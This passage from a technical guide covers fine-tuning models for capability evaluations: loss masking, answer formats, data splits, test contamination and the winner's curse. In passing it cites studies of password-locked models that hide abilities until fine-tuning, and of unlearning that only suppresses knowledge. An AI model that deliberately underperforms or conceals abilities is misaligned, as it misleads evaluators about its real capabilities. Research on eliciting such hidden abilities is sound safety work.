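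Instead of masking the question completely, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, gave questions and answers separate weights:

L = −(λ_q Σ log p(question tokens) + λ_a Σ log p(answer tokens)) / N

Here N is the number of tokens with a weight above zero. The usual masked loss has λ_q = 0 and λ_a = 1. The experiments covered 525 trained models, using five base models, three instruction datasets and weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The usual loss was not the best for any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and equal weights were best for only one.

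The best weights scored an average of 6.55% higher than the usual loss, in relative terms. The improvement was over 10% in six combinations and under 5% in the other nine. However, the researchers picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmark scores they reported, so some of the improvement is probably luck. They also used the same learning rate for every set of weights on a given model. The study shows that masking can matter a good deal, but it is weak evidence for any particular weight.

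Chatterjee and colleagues cite earlier findings that including the question in the loss helps mainly when prompts are long and answers are short, or when there are few training examples. The invented example fits that description, so the evaluator has reason to try training with and without the question in the loss and compare the results on her validation set. The difference may be small. *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025) reports an average score of 39.4 without masking the question and 38.7 with masking, in a controlled comparison using 30,000 synthetic examples.

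A masking program has to find where the answer starts. The code in the Hitchhiker's Guide searches for the marker that opens the reply. If the evaluator changes the template but not the search text, the program may find no answer to train on. When she prints the token sequence, she should also print which tokens count in the loss.

### Letters, full text and reasoning

A multiple-choice answer written as a single letter is easy to score but gives the model little to learn from, and the model may pick up which position is usually right. The full text of the option gives the model more to learn from, but the scorer then has to accept different wordings. The evaluator could put the letter first and the text after it. Alderete and colleagues trained adapters to label prompts as safe or unsafe, and the adapters improved when a reason followed the label. The option text might help in a similar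 way, although answering multiple-choice questions is a different task.

Putting reasoning before the answer in training examples also changes how the model works at test time. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but when it writes out intermediate steps, it can use each result in the next step. Training on bare answers teaches it to answer immediately, so it has to solve the whole problem without written steps. Its score can then fall below the prompted score, even if it can still do every step.

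Ali and Hossain (2026) tested this in *MathShikkha* with 1,030 maths problems in Bangla. They trained four small models either on the answers alone or on reasoning from GPT-5.4 followed by the answers, keeping the data split, masking and scoring the same. On new problems from the same source, training on the reasoning made no reliable difference for three of the models. The table gives accuracy on up to 432 school-textbook problems from elsewhere.

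| Model | No training | Answers only | Reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.8% | 46.5% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.6% | 37.7% | 65.8% |
| GanitLLM-4B | 67.2% | 45.1% | 72.1% |
| Mathstral-7B | 25.7% | 26.2% | 49.8% |

Answer-only training lowered the scores of three of the models by more than 20 points each. Part of the drop may come from overfitting to the training source, but the lack of written steps also seems to matter. After answer-only training, Qwen scored 57% on one-step problems and 26% on three-step ones. After training with reasoning, it scored 72% and 62%. An evaluator who tested only on problems from the training source would have missed these differences.

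The format matters less when a task needs little reasoning. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found that telling reasoning models to give only the answer, in as few tokens as possible, lowered their scores by 1.4 to 3.9 points. In *From Detection to Understanding* (2026), a study of traffic video, a model trained on answers averaged 52.9%. A model trained with reasoning averaged 53.9% when it answered directly and 54.4% when it reasoned first.

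### Labels against reasoning on financial headlines

Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, made a more detailed comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 kinds of event, using 200,000 headlines for which the larger Qwen3-32B had written labels and reasoning. Every run used a rank-32 adapter and one epoch, and they repeated each configuration with three seeds. When they trained on reasoning, the loss was

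L = λ × (average loss on the label) + (1 − λ) × (average loss on the reasoning)

so that long reasoning could not outweigh a short label. They scored 10,000 test headlines in two ways. One reads the label out of the model's written reply. The other compares the probabilities that the model gives to the 35 labels directly after the prompt. The table shows one of their configurations.

| Training | Written reply | Label probabilities |
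|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 52.6% |
| Labels only | 80.7% | 84.1% |
| Reasoning, λ = 0.1 | 82.0% | 72.3% |
| Reasoning, λ = 0.5 | 80.8% | 74.5% |
| Reasoning, λ = 0.9 | 78.9% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning, λ = 1 | 76.3% | 57.1% |

Training on labels added 32 points when the score was based on label probabilities and 3 points under the other scoring method. The untrained model could evidently name the right label far more often than its label probabilities suggested, so most of the 32 points probably came from the model learning to start its reply with the label.

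Ashkboos and colleagues conclude that reasoning adds nothing to what labels achieve on this task. That holds for the label probabilities, but at λ = 0.1 written replies were slightly more accurate than after label-only training, in this configuration and others. The probability method also puts the reasoning-trained models at a disadvantage, because it measures the label's probability directly after the prompt, whereas these models learned to give the label after the reasoning. At λ = 1, only the label counted in the loss, but the reasoning still came before it in the training text. That model scored slightly lower than it had before training, which the researchers attribute to the difference in context between training and testing. They ran every test with Qwen3's reasoning mode off, so the results don't show how well the reasoning-trained models would do with it on.

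To find good settings for label-only training, they made 432 runs and kept only the five configurations that beat the untrained model on every measure, including three tests of general ability. Four of the five had a learning rate (η) of 0.00005, and four had an α of 8. The effective step size, αη/r, was 0.0000125 in three and 0.000025 in two. The number of warm-up steps, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value, made little difference.

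This filter favours smaller training steps, since larger ones are more likely to damage other abilities. It also helps explain why label-only training looks harmless here but harmful in Ali and Hossain's study, because the filter had removed the settings that did harm. An evaluator who cares only about the score on one task should run her own sweep instead of copying these values.

### Long examples

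Training programs cut off examples that exceed a maximum length, which is 2,048 tokens in the sample code in the Hitchhiker's Guide. If a question and its worked solution take up 2,650 tokens, the program typically drops the last 602, including the final answer and the end token. The model then learns to write reasoning that never reaches an answer.

The evaluator should count the examples that exceed the length limit before training, then raise the limit, remove those examples or shorten them. Ashkboos and colleagues cite earlier work in which summarised reasoning usually did better than reasoning cut to the same length. In their own experiments, summaries about a quarter as long as the original reasoning produced written replies about as accurate as those from the full reasoning, but longer summaries did slightly worse.

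Limiting the length of replies during the test does similar damage. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) allows 256 tokens for replies to its step-by-step reasoning prompt. After training with reasoning, the Qwen model in Ali and Hossain's study wrote replies with a median length of 302 tokens, so that limit would have cut off more than half of them.

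## Splitting the items and keeping test answers out of training

Fine-tuning teaches a model whatever its examples contain, including any test answers. These can get into the training data in several ways, and only exact copies are easy to find.

### How test answers get into training

Exact duplicates often appear when someone merges two collections that drew on the same source, so that the same question ends up in both the training set and the test set. Paraphrases, which ask the same question in other words, can appear even within a single benchmark. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found them in WMDP, the set of questions on hazardous knowledge that Tamirisa and colleagues used to test their safeguard. One question asks what grunts are in the context of Covenant, a hacking tool, and another asks the same thing with the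 two halves of the sentence swapped. A random split can easily put one in the training set and the other in the test set.

Items can also come from the same template. WMDP has a set of questions that show a short program and ask which input would make it return a particular number. A model that trains on several of these practises the procedure it needs for the rest. Questions about the same source passage share facts, so one can give away another's answer. For example, a training question about which company a woman founded nearly answers a test question about who founded that company.

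Demonstrations can also leak test answers, because evaluators often have a stronger model write them. If that model learned the test items in pretraining, it may reproduce some of them when asked for new practice questions, and the evaluator may then train on test answers without opening the test set. The tested model's pretraining data may also have included the test items, which would mean the leak happened before the evaluator started.

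*A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) classifies the forms that leaked test items can take. The training data may contain only part of a test set, or the items may be scattered through other text. Someone may have removed the questions and left the answers, reworded either one, changed the format or added extra material. Palavalli and colleagues do not count training on the questions alone as contamination, although they expect it to raise scores. By that definition, Wang and Heckel's method, which trains on test questions without their answers, is not contamination.

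They also measured how leakage affects a score, using GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model that is tiny by current standards. They divided each dataset into three equal splits: training examples, test examples and other examples from the same source. In some runs, they continued the model's pretraining on one of these splits before fine-tuning it. SQuAD asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and the Children's Book Test has multiple-choice questions on children's stories. The table gives the share of answers that matched exactly, averaged over three runs.

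| Training | SQuAD | Children's Book Test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the training split | 41.8% | 19.4% |
| Fine-tuning on the test split | 55.7% | 54.3% |
| Pretraining on other examples, then fine-tuning on the training split | 52.4% | 44.2% |
| Pretraining on the test split, then fine-tuning on the training split | 53.4% | 52.1% |

Fine-tuning on the test split instead of the training split raised the score by 14 points on SQuAD and 35 points on the Children's Book Test. The model still got almost half of the test questions wrong, so a middling score does not rule out leakage.

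The last two rows help separate leakage from extra practice. On SQuAD, pretraining on clean examples added almost 11 points, and replacing them with the test items added only one more, about as much as scores vary between runs. On the Children's Book Test, the same replacement added 8 points. An evaluator who suspects a batch of training data can similarly swap it for an equal amount of data she knows to be clean and compare the scores. Larger models memorise more, as Palavalli and colleagues point out, so leakage would probably add more to their scores.

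### Four questions on one passage

In the invented example, the 1,000 questions come from 250 passages, with four questions on each. Suppose the evaluator assigns questions to the training, validation and test sets at random. Each test question has three siblings, meaning the other questions on its passage, among the remaining 999 items. Of those 999, 400 are in the training set and 599 are not. The probability that none of the three siblings is in the training set is

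(599/999) × (598/998) × (597/997) ≈ 0.22

so about 78% of test questions have at least one sibling that the model trained on. If that raises the chance of a right answer by 10 points, the test score is too high by

0.78 × 10 ≈ 8 points

and the model would have scored about 53% on new passages instead of 61%. The siblings would then account for 8 of the 19 points that the model gained from fine-tuning. The error would be larger if each additional sibling helped as much as the first one. A test question has 1.2 siblings in the training set on average, so the score would be about 12 points too high.

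The 10 points are an assumption, but an evaluator who has already used a random split can estimate the real figure. About 392 of her 500 test questions will have a sibling in the training set and about 108 will not. Because the split was random, the model should do about equally well on both groups before fine-tuning. If a gap appears after fine-tuning, the siblings are the likely cause. With groups of this size, the gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so she could probably detect a 10-point effect but not measure it precisely.

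A group split avoids the problem by keeping all the questions on a passage in the same set. She puts 100 passages in the training set, 25 in the validation set and 125 in the test set, which gives 400, 100 and 500 questions. No test question then shares a passage with a training question. The validation questions also need to come from passages that aren't in the training set, because otherwise the validation score would favour settings that make the model memorise passages.

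The score is also less precise than it would be with 500 unrelated questions, because a model that misunderstands a passage will tend to get several questions on it wrong. If there are four questions per passage and the correlation between answers on the same passage is 0.2, the variance of the score is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times as large, and the standard error rises from 2.2 points to 2.8.

The evaluator has to decide how large a group should be. If two passages from the same encyclopedia article repeat each other's facts, she should keep the whole article in one group. Questions built from the same template also belong in one group, even when their subjects differ.

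### What a score on each split can show

Splits differ in how similar the test items are to items in the training set. The table starts with the split where they are most similar.

| Split | What the evaluator keeps out of training | What a high test score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The test questions themselves | The trained model can answer further questions on the same material |
| By group | Every question from the same passage or template | It can answer questions on new passages of a familiar kind |
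| By topic | Every question on the same subject | What it gained from training carries over to other subjects |
| By date | Everything written after a chosen date | It can answer questions that are newer than its training data |
| By independent fact | Anything that would help someone guess the tested facts | It already knew the facts before fine-tuning |

A random split can be appropriate when the evaluator is worried about an attacker who has a textbook. That attacker can train a model on questions from every chapter and then ask it about those same chapters, so the evaluator wants the score to include any help the model gets from sibling questions. It is a mistake, though, to report a score from a random split as if it applied to new passages.

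Low scores are harder to interpret when the split is stricter. If a model trains on chemistry and does badly on law, it may know no law, or the training may have affected only how it answers chemistry questions. Training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others in Greenblatt and colleagues' locked model, but if a model's ability were hidden separately in each subject, training on one subject might not unlock the others as easily.

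Unlike the other splits, a split by date addresses the problem of test questions that were already in a model's pretraining data, which rearranging old questions can't fix. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) looked for this earlier exposure by testing 12 models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets. They compared each dataset's release date with the date when the model's developers collected its training data. The models were much more likely to do better than always guessing the most common label on datasets released before their training data was collected.

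Li and Flanigan checked whether newer datasets were simply harder, and found no relation between a dataset's release year and the accuracy of models fine-tuned for its task. A recently released dataset can still be contaminated, however. GPT-3 models did surprisingly well on a dataset about central bank statements that came out after their stated cut-off. Its creators had tried their questions on GPT-3 before releasing it, and OpenAI may have used those queries in later training. A new benchmark may also reuse old questions, so the date that matters is when each question was written.

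### Testing on facts that training could not teach

A split by independent fact is the hardest to build, but it gives the most information about what a model knew before fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger used such splits to test whether unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model) erases the knowledge or only makes the model stop using it.

One study took facts that an unlearning method was supposed to remove and divided them into five parts of 157 facts each. After unlearning, the researchers retrained the model on four parts (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone guess when Pac-Man came out, so if retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights. For MMLU, they divided the questions by subject, training on four broad categories and testing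 on another.

Their measure of success was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

with both accuracies taken on the held-out facts, after the same retraining. Most experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods. The recovery rate was at least 88% for knowledge that the model had acquired in pretraining, as long as the unlearning had not done much damage to its other abilities. Most of the knowledge was therefore hidden and not erased.

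Deeb and Roger could train for longer than earlier researchers because their facts were independent. The earlier researchers had retrained on facts related to the ones they tested, so they had to use very few to avoid teaching the answers. Evaluators of dangerous abilities have the same reason to want independent facts. If theKnowledge in the demonstrations is independent of the knowledge being tested, the demonstrations can teach the model the answer format and make it willing to answer without teaching it the answers.

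The facts have to be independent, so Deeb and Roger made sure of this in one dataset by pairing random names with random birth years. They took a model that had never learned these birth years, trained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. It scored 31.2% on four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. The excess may be luck, since they tried six learning rates and six numbers of epochs and kept the best score on the tested facts. An evaluator can run a similar control if she has a model that she knows lacks the knowledge.

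The researchers designed the birthday dataset to avoid leakage, but in an early version a few names appeared more than once with different birth years. Retraining on that version seemed to recover the unlearned birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and the recovery rate fell below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. Leakage had reversed the conclusion for those two methods. The researchers had taught the model these birthdays by fine-tuning, and they suspect that knowledge gained that way is easier to remove.

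Real benchmarks need a lot of pruning. Deeb and Roger started with the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They used keywords to find template families, then compared the remaining questions with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They removed questions that were too similar to another one and checked by hand that the closest remaining pairs were about different facts. This left 785 questions. They report that most of the 2,475 exclusions were false positives, meaning questions that could have safely stayed in. Filtering this aggressively is reasonable because a missed duplicate makes the score wrong, while a smaller test set only makes it less precise.

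The approach suits knowledge better than skills. Coding problems draw on the same skill, so training on some will teach something that helps with the others. The approach can also miss knowledge that a model suppresses separately for each fact. Deeb and Roger tested such a case by teaching a model random birthdays, then training it to suppress some while still giving others. Its accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. They caution that this artificial case may not resemble natural ones.

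### Test items from pretraining

Memorised test answers may affect a score more after fine-tuning than before it. Like other hidden abilities, they may not show up in a prompted score, and Deeb and Roger found that fine-tuning can bring out even isolated facts. A benchmark could therefore seem unaffected when the evaluator prompts the model but give an inflated score after she fine-tunes it.

The most direct evidence comes from Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*. They continued the pretraining of four small models (two from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Gemma 3, with 0.5 to 4 billion weights) on 25 billion tokens. They trained a clean and a contaminated version of each model. For the contaminated version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test sets of GSM8K and MBPP, a collection of Python programming problems. The contaminated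 versions soon scored higher on these tests, but their lead shrank to little or nothing as training continued.

The researchers then fine-tuned both versions on the benchmarks' official training sets, which contained no test items. The contaminated versions moved ahead again, by more than 2 points in nearly every case. They gained no such advantage on GSM-Plus, which has altered versions of GSM8K problems, or on HumanEval, another programming test. Fine-tuning apparently brought out memorised answers without making the contaminated models better at mathematics or programming. The difference between the contaminated and uncontaminated tests was greater for larger models.

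Reinforcement learning also widened the lead, usually by less than fine-tuning did. But after reinforcement learning, the contaminated models did better on the altered problems too. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the test items had partly served as good training data.

These effects are small relative to the sampling error on tests of this size. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so if two models each score about 50%, the 95% interval for the difference between them is nearly 4 points either way, though it is narrower if they tend to get the same questions right. The error bars also leave out the variation between training runs with different seeds, which could easily reach 2 points. The pattern is convincing mainly because it recurs across models and tasks.

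Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found an opposite effect in heavily contaminated models. They pretrained very small models (up to 344 million weights) on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, then fine-tuned them on the MATH training set. Fine-tuning lowered the loss on the test problems for models pretrained on fewer than 10 copies, as it would for a clean model, but raised it for models pretrained on more than 10. On altered problems, fine-tuning usually lowered the loss even for contaminated models, so they were learning some mathematics while forgetting the test solutions.

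The two results are compatible. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, models with about 100 copies or more could already recite the test solutions, so fine-tuning had a lot to overwrite. Kocyigit and Yildirim's models no longer showed any advantage when fine-tuning began. The amount of fine-tuning may also matter. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) reports that large-scale fine-tuning on programming tasks removed the effect of contamination from GPT-2. Scores stayed inflated with 500 examples and fewer than five epochs, or with no fine-tuning. The evaluator's 400 examples and three epochs are closer to the small-scale case.

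There is direct evidence that fine-tuning can bring out memorised test answers, but it comes from small models and single training runs. Nobody has shown how large the effect is in the models that developers test for dangerous abilities.

An evaluator can check for memorisation by writing altered versions of her test questions and measuring the gain from fine-tuning on both sets. If the score rose from 42% to 61% on the original questions but from 41% to 52% on the altered ones, the extra 8-point gain on the originals would suggest memorisation. For calculation questions, she should change the numbers and the correct answer as well as the wording, because a model that has memorised the original may give the same answer to a paraphrase.

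### How evaluators check for overlap

Checks on fine-tuning data usually start with exact matches and then look for long shared sequences of words. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, audited a pool of 6,072,160 training examples from 309 tasks against six benchmarks. They lowercased the text, removed punctuation and prompt wrappers, and found no exact duplicates. They then looked for 13-token sequences that appeared in both a training example and a test item. This flagged fewer than 1% of the items in five of the benchmarks, but 275 of the 1,324 items (20.77%) in MATH-hard, which contains the most difficult problems in MATH.

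A shared sequence is a reason to read both items, but it doesn't prove a leak. Many maths problems include the condition that a, b and c are positive real numbers with a certain sum, and that phrase alone can be 13 tokens long. But the pool also contains collections of maths problems, so some of the 275 may be real copies. Chanda and colleagues describe the 275 as candidates that need further review. They also describe searching for paraphrases by meaning, but give no results for that search.

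The figure doesn't measure how much the scores were inflated, because the audit covered the whole pool and most of the models in the study trained on only 25,000 or 50,000 examples from it. An evaluator can report the score with and without the flagged items. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 40% on all 1,324 problems and 35% on the 1,049 that were not flagged. That means it scored 59% on the 275 flagged problems. If the model had no such gap between flagged and unflagged problems before fine-tuning, the evaluator should suspect leakage and rely on the 35%.

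The 13-token test also misses a lot. The two questions about Covenant have eight words each, so neither is long enough to match. In a question of 40 words, changing the 13th, 26th and 39th leaves no run of 13 unchanged words. Palavalli and colleagues found that reworded test items could still raise scores, and they warn that common ways of removing contaminated data generally fail to detect these items.

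Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, added several steps to catch rewording. They had built 1,535 tasks for training an AI agent that works through a computer's command line, and compared them with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. They found no shared run of 13 words. Next they computed the Jaccard similarity of each pair,

J = (five-word sequences in both texts) / (five-word sequences in either text)

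which is 1 for texts with the same set of sequences and 0 for texts that share none. The highest value was 0.006. They also compared the overall vocabulary of the two texts and looked for shared runs of mathematical symbols.

They selected the 190 most similar pairs from these searches and used a language model, GPT-5.6-luna, to compare the full descriptions in each pair and determine whether one task was a copy or a light rewording of the other. The model classified none of the 190 pairs as contaminated or uncertain.

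The result makes copying unlikely, but the review could have missed some paraphrases. There are almost 5 million possible pairs, and the reviewing model saw only those selected by searches that relied on shared words or symbols. A paraphrase in entirely different words could have scored too low to be selected. An embedding search like Deeb and Roger's would be more likely to find it. Zou and colleagues also don't say how often the reviewing model misses a true paraphrase.

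Their audit compared only task descriptions. The agent trained on 2,852 worked solutions that another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote, and those solutions could contain test material that the descriptions do not. An evaluator who uses a model to write demonstrations should run the overlap check on the full text of each example, including the reasoning and the answer.

Outsiders can rarely search a model's pretraining data, so some methods test the model itself, for example by asking it to produce benchmark items or checking whether it reproduces an official answer word for word. Li and Flanigan say these methods and searches of training data have high precision but low recall, so a positive result is usually right but many cases are missed. Comparing scores on older and newer datasets has high recall but low precision, because scores can differ for other reasons. Li and Flanigan give no percentages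 for either kind of error.

Other detectors use the probability the model gives each test item. Researchers often measure these detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks an item from the training data above one that was not in it, so 50% is no better than guessing. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when models trained on benchmark items then had further reinforcement learning, the AUROC fell for every detector tested on every benchmark. Longer reinforcement learning weakened the evidence further. Most current reasoning models have had reinforcement learning, so a negative result from such a detector is weak evidence that a model did not train on the test items.

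An evaluator can measure the error rate of her overlap check. She could take 50 test questions, add exact copies and paraphrases of them to a duplicate of the training file, and run the check on that duplicate. If the check finds all 50 copies but only 10 of the paraphrases, finding nothing in the real training file is good evidence that it contains no exact copies but poor evidence that it contains no paraphrases. She has to delete the altered file afterwards so that nobody trains on it.

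## Choosing settings on the test set and fitting the benchmark instead of the ability

A score can be too high even when no test question has leaked into training. If an evaluator picks the settings that score highest on the test set, that score is partly luck. And if the same people wrote the training and test questions, the model may learn the writers' habits instead of the subject.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

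Suppose the evaluator tries 12 combinations of learning rate and epochs, each of which would get 60% on an endless supply of similar questions. On 500 test questions, the standard error of each score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points. Any single score is about as likely to be too low as too high. But each has an 84.1% chance of falling below 62.2%, so if their errors are independent, the chance that all 12 do is 0.841¹², or about 13%. The best of the 12 will usually be higher than that.

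On average, the best of k equally good settings beats its true accuracy by

m_k × σ × √(1 − ρ)

where σ is the standard error, ρ is the correlation between the errors, and m_k is the average of the largest of k draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The value of m_k is 0.85 for three settings, 1.63 for 12 and 2.51 for 100. With independent errors, the excess for 12 settings is 1.63 × 2.2, or 3.6 points.

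In practice, the settings' errors are correlated, because all 12 are tested on the same questions. The error they share doesn't affect which setting scores highest, so only the error specific to each setting inflates the winning score. If the correlation is 0.5, the excess is 2.5 points. The excess also shrinks if one setting is much better than the others, since it would win without any luck.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) corrects for it on leaderboards by adjusting the winning model's score downwards.

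### Choosing on a small validation set

The evaluator can remove the bias by choosing a setting on the validation set and scoring only that setting on the test set, because luck on the validation questions doesn't carry over to new ones. However, she has only 100 validation questions, which makes the standard error 4.9 points, so she will often choose a mediocre setting.

To see how much this costs, suppose the true accuracies of the 12 settings vary around 60% with a standard deviation, τ, of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the chosen setting is better than the average one by

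m_k × τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

The table compares her options.

| How she chooses | True accuracy of the chosen setting | Score she reports, on average |
|---|---|---|
| By score on 100 validation questions | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| By score on 300 validation questions | 61.9% | 61.9% |
| By score on the 500 test questions | 62.2% | 64.8% |
| With perfect knowledge | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Choosing on the test set finds a setting that is 1 point better but overstates its accuracy by 2.6 points. A larger validation set gives most of that improvement without the bias. Moving 200 questions from the test set to the validation set would raise the standard error of her final score from 2.2 to 2.8 points, which seems acceptable.

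Very small validation sets barely distinguish between settings. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) describes runs in which MIPROv2, a program that searches for good prompts, used 16 validation items. Six to nine candidates tied for the best score, and the program kept the first.

### How much bias the password-lock study could have

Greenblatt and colleagues used their test problems to choose among three numbers of epochs, averaging over three seeds. The test sets held about 770 coding problems, 750 faulty programs to explain, 2,500 maths problems and 3,100 MMLU questions. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard errors are 1.8 percentage points for the two coding tasks, 1.0 for maths and 0.9 for MMLU.

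If the three options were equally good and their errors independent, the bias would be 0.85 times these values, or about 1.5 points for the coding tasks and 0.8 for the others. Differences between seeds add a little to the bias. If single runs had a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, the average of three runs would have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the bias for the coding tasks would rise to about 1.8 points. The true bias is probably lower, because all the runs used the same problems.

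This bias hardly matters for the study's main question, whether a few demonstrations recover most of a hidden ability. With a 30-point gap between the locked score and the ceiling, a bias of 1.5 points would raise the recovered share by 5 percentage points. The researchers made the choice separately for each number of demonstrations, so the bias should be similar for each. Because the bias raises scores, correcting it would strengthen their finding that scores for code explanations stayed well below the ceiling.

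The bias from choosing the best of three scores would matter for a claim that training had reached the ceiling exactly, because the ceiling was not obtained that way. It would also matter when comparing two methods whose scores are a point apart. Greenblatt and colleagues tuned one family of reinforcement learning methods in much the same way, by choosing the best of three learning rates, but did not do so for the others.

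### When taking the best run is defensible

On the worst-case view, an evaluator has a good reason to look for the best run, because an attacker would do the same.

This justifies choosing the best run, but not reporting its original score. If all 12 settings have a true accuracy of 60%, an attacker who picks the one that scored 63.6% still gets 60% on new problems. The inflation also grows with the number of settings the evaluator tries. With 100 settings instead of 12, the best score would exceed the true accuracy by 5.5 points on average, although the model would be no more dangerous.

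The remedy is to score the chosen run again on questions that weren't used to choose it. This shows whether the run really is better than the others or was just lucky, in which case its score will fall. An evaluator without fresh questions can split the test passages in half beforehand, choose a run using one half, and report its score on the other.

A worst-case evaluator who would still rather err on the high side can report an upper confidence limit. A score of 60% on 500 fresh questions has a one-sided 95% limit of

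60 + 1.64 × 2.2 = 63.6%

This happens to equal the average best score of 12 equal settings, but the limit stays the same however many settings she tried.

### The expected best score

Someone who wants to know how much tuning a score required can use a formula from Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*. It estimates the best validation score that a researcher would get, on average, from n randomly chosen settings:

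E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the different scores v in the runs already made, and P is the share of those runs that scored at or below v, or strictly below v, depending on the term. Each share is raised to the power n because the best of n scores is at most v only if all n scores are at most v.

For example, five random settings score 48%, 55%, 58%, 61% and 63%. The expected best score is 57.0% with one attempt (the average), 59.9% with two and 62.1% with five. Plotting these values shows whether a model did well immediately or only after many attempts.

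The number of attempts at tuning can change which model looks better. When Dodge and colleagues compared two ways of classifying the sentiment of sentences, a simple statistical method had the higher expected score with fewer than 10 attempts, and a neural network did better with more. For a question-answering model, the expected score matched the published one only after about 55 attempts, or 18 days on one graphics processor.

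Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula gives values that are too low on average. It effectively draws settings with replacement, so it can count the same run twice. Drawing without replacement removes the bias and gives 60.6% for two attempts in the example. In one of their simulations, with 25 runs, the original formula ranked the worse of two networks first when n was between 20 and 25. With 50 runs, 95% confidence intervals from resampling the runs contained the true value only 70% of the time by n = 20.

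Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) later compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. An estimator that is slightly low but steady can be more useful for comparisons than one that is right on average but varies more. Both kinds are safer when n is well below the number of runs.

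The formula also assumes that the settings are independent random draws. The earlier learning-rate sweep breaks this assumption, because the evaluator spaces the rates evenly and extends the range when the best one is at the edge. The formula doesn't remove the winner's curse either, because the best validation score it estimates includes luck. With 12 equally good settings and 100 validation questions, the expected best score would rise from 60% for one setting to about 68% for all 12, without any improvement in the model.

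### Habits and cues in the questions

Re-scoring on fresh questions corrects for luck, but it will not reveal that a model has learned the benchmark's quirks if the fresh questions share them. Suppose the correct answer is C in 35% of both the training and test questions. A model that knows 45% of the answers and guesses the rest at random would score 59%. If it learns to answer C whenever it is unsure, it will score 64%.

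The evaluator can prevent this by shuffling the order of the options in every question. Other cues are harder to remove. Correct options may be longer or more carefully worded than wrong ones, and three wrong options may be similar enough that the right one stands out. A question writer may also favour certain topics or phrases. Four hundred examples from one source may be enough for a model to learn some of these cues, none of which would help an attacker with a real problem.

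### Training with the question hidden

One way to find cues in the answer options is to train a model without showing it the questions. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to choose the correct answer from the options alone. They used each benchmark's training set if it had one, and otherwise trained on half of the test set and scored the other half. Their benchmarks included SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions, and MMMU-Pro, which normally includes pictures that they also hid.

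| Benchmark | Chance | Score with the question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |

These cues persisted in TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, even after it was revised. In the original version, a model could score well by choosing the odd one out of four options. TruthfulQA's revised version has only two options, but the fine-tuned model still scored 83% without seeing the question.

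Using a language model to write the wrong options may make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to expand MMLU's four options to ten, and the score with the question hidden rose even though the score expected from guessing fell. On an imitation of MMLU written entirely by a language model, the hidden-question score was 61%. An evaluator who generates questions this way should therefore check them for this problem before using them.

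Testing a model only by prompting can miss cues that it would learn to use through fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored only 23% when prompted with just the answer options. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up version of HellaSwag, on which prompted models do worse when the question is hidden. After fine-tuning, the score with the question hidden was 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag, so the cleaning had not removed the cues that a model can learn from training.

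A high score with the question hidden shows that cues exist, but not that a model uses them when it can see the question. Some success may also come from legitimate reasoning, such as ruling out an option that is false whatever the question is. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested 12 models on the options alone and argues that such success is not always a flaw. Letting the models reason before answering improved accuracy in 27 of 36 model-benchmark combinations when they saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options.

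*BenchMarker* (2026) found that questions models could answer from the options alone were much easier for models that also saw the question. But its own method, which takes a vote of three models and considers how they reached their answers, flagged questions on which models did slightly worse. So deleting every question that a model can answer from the options alone could remove many sound ones.

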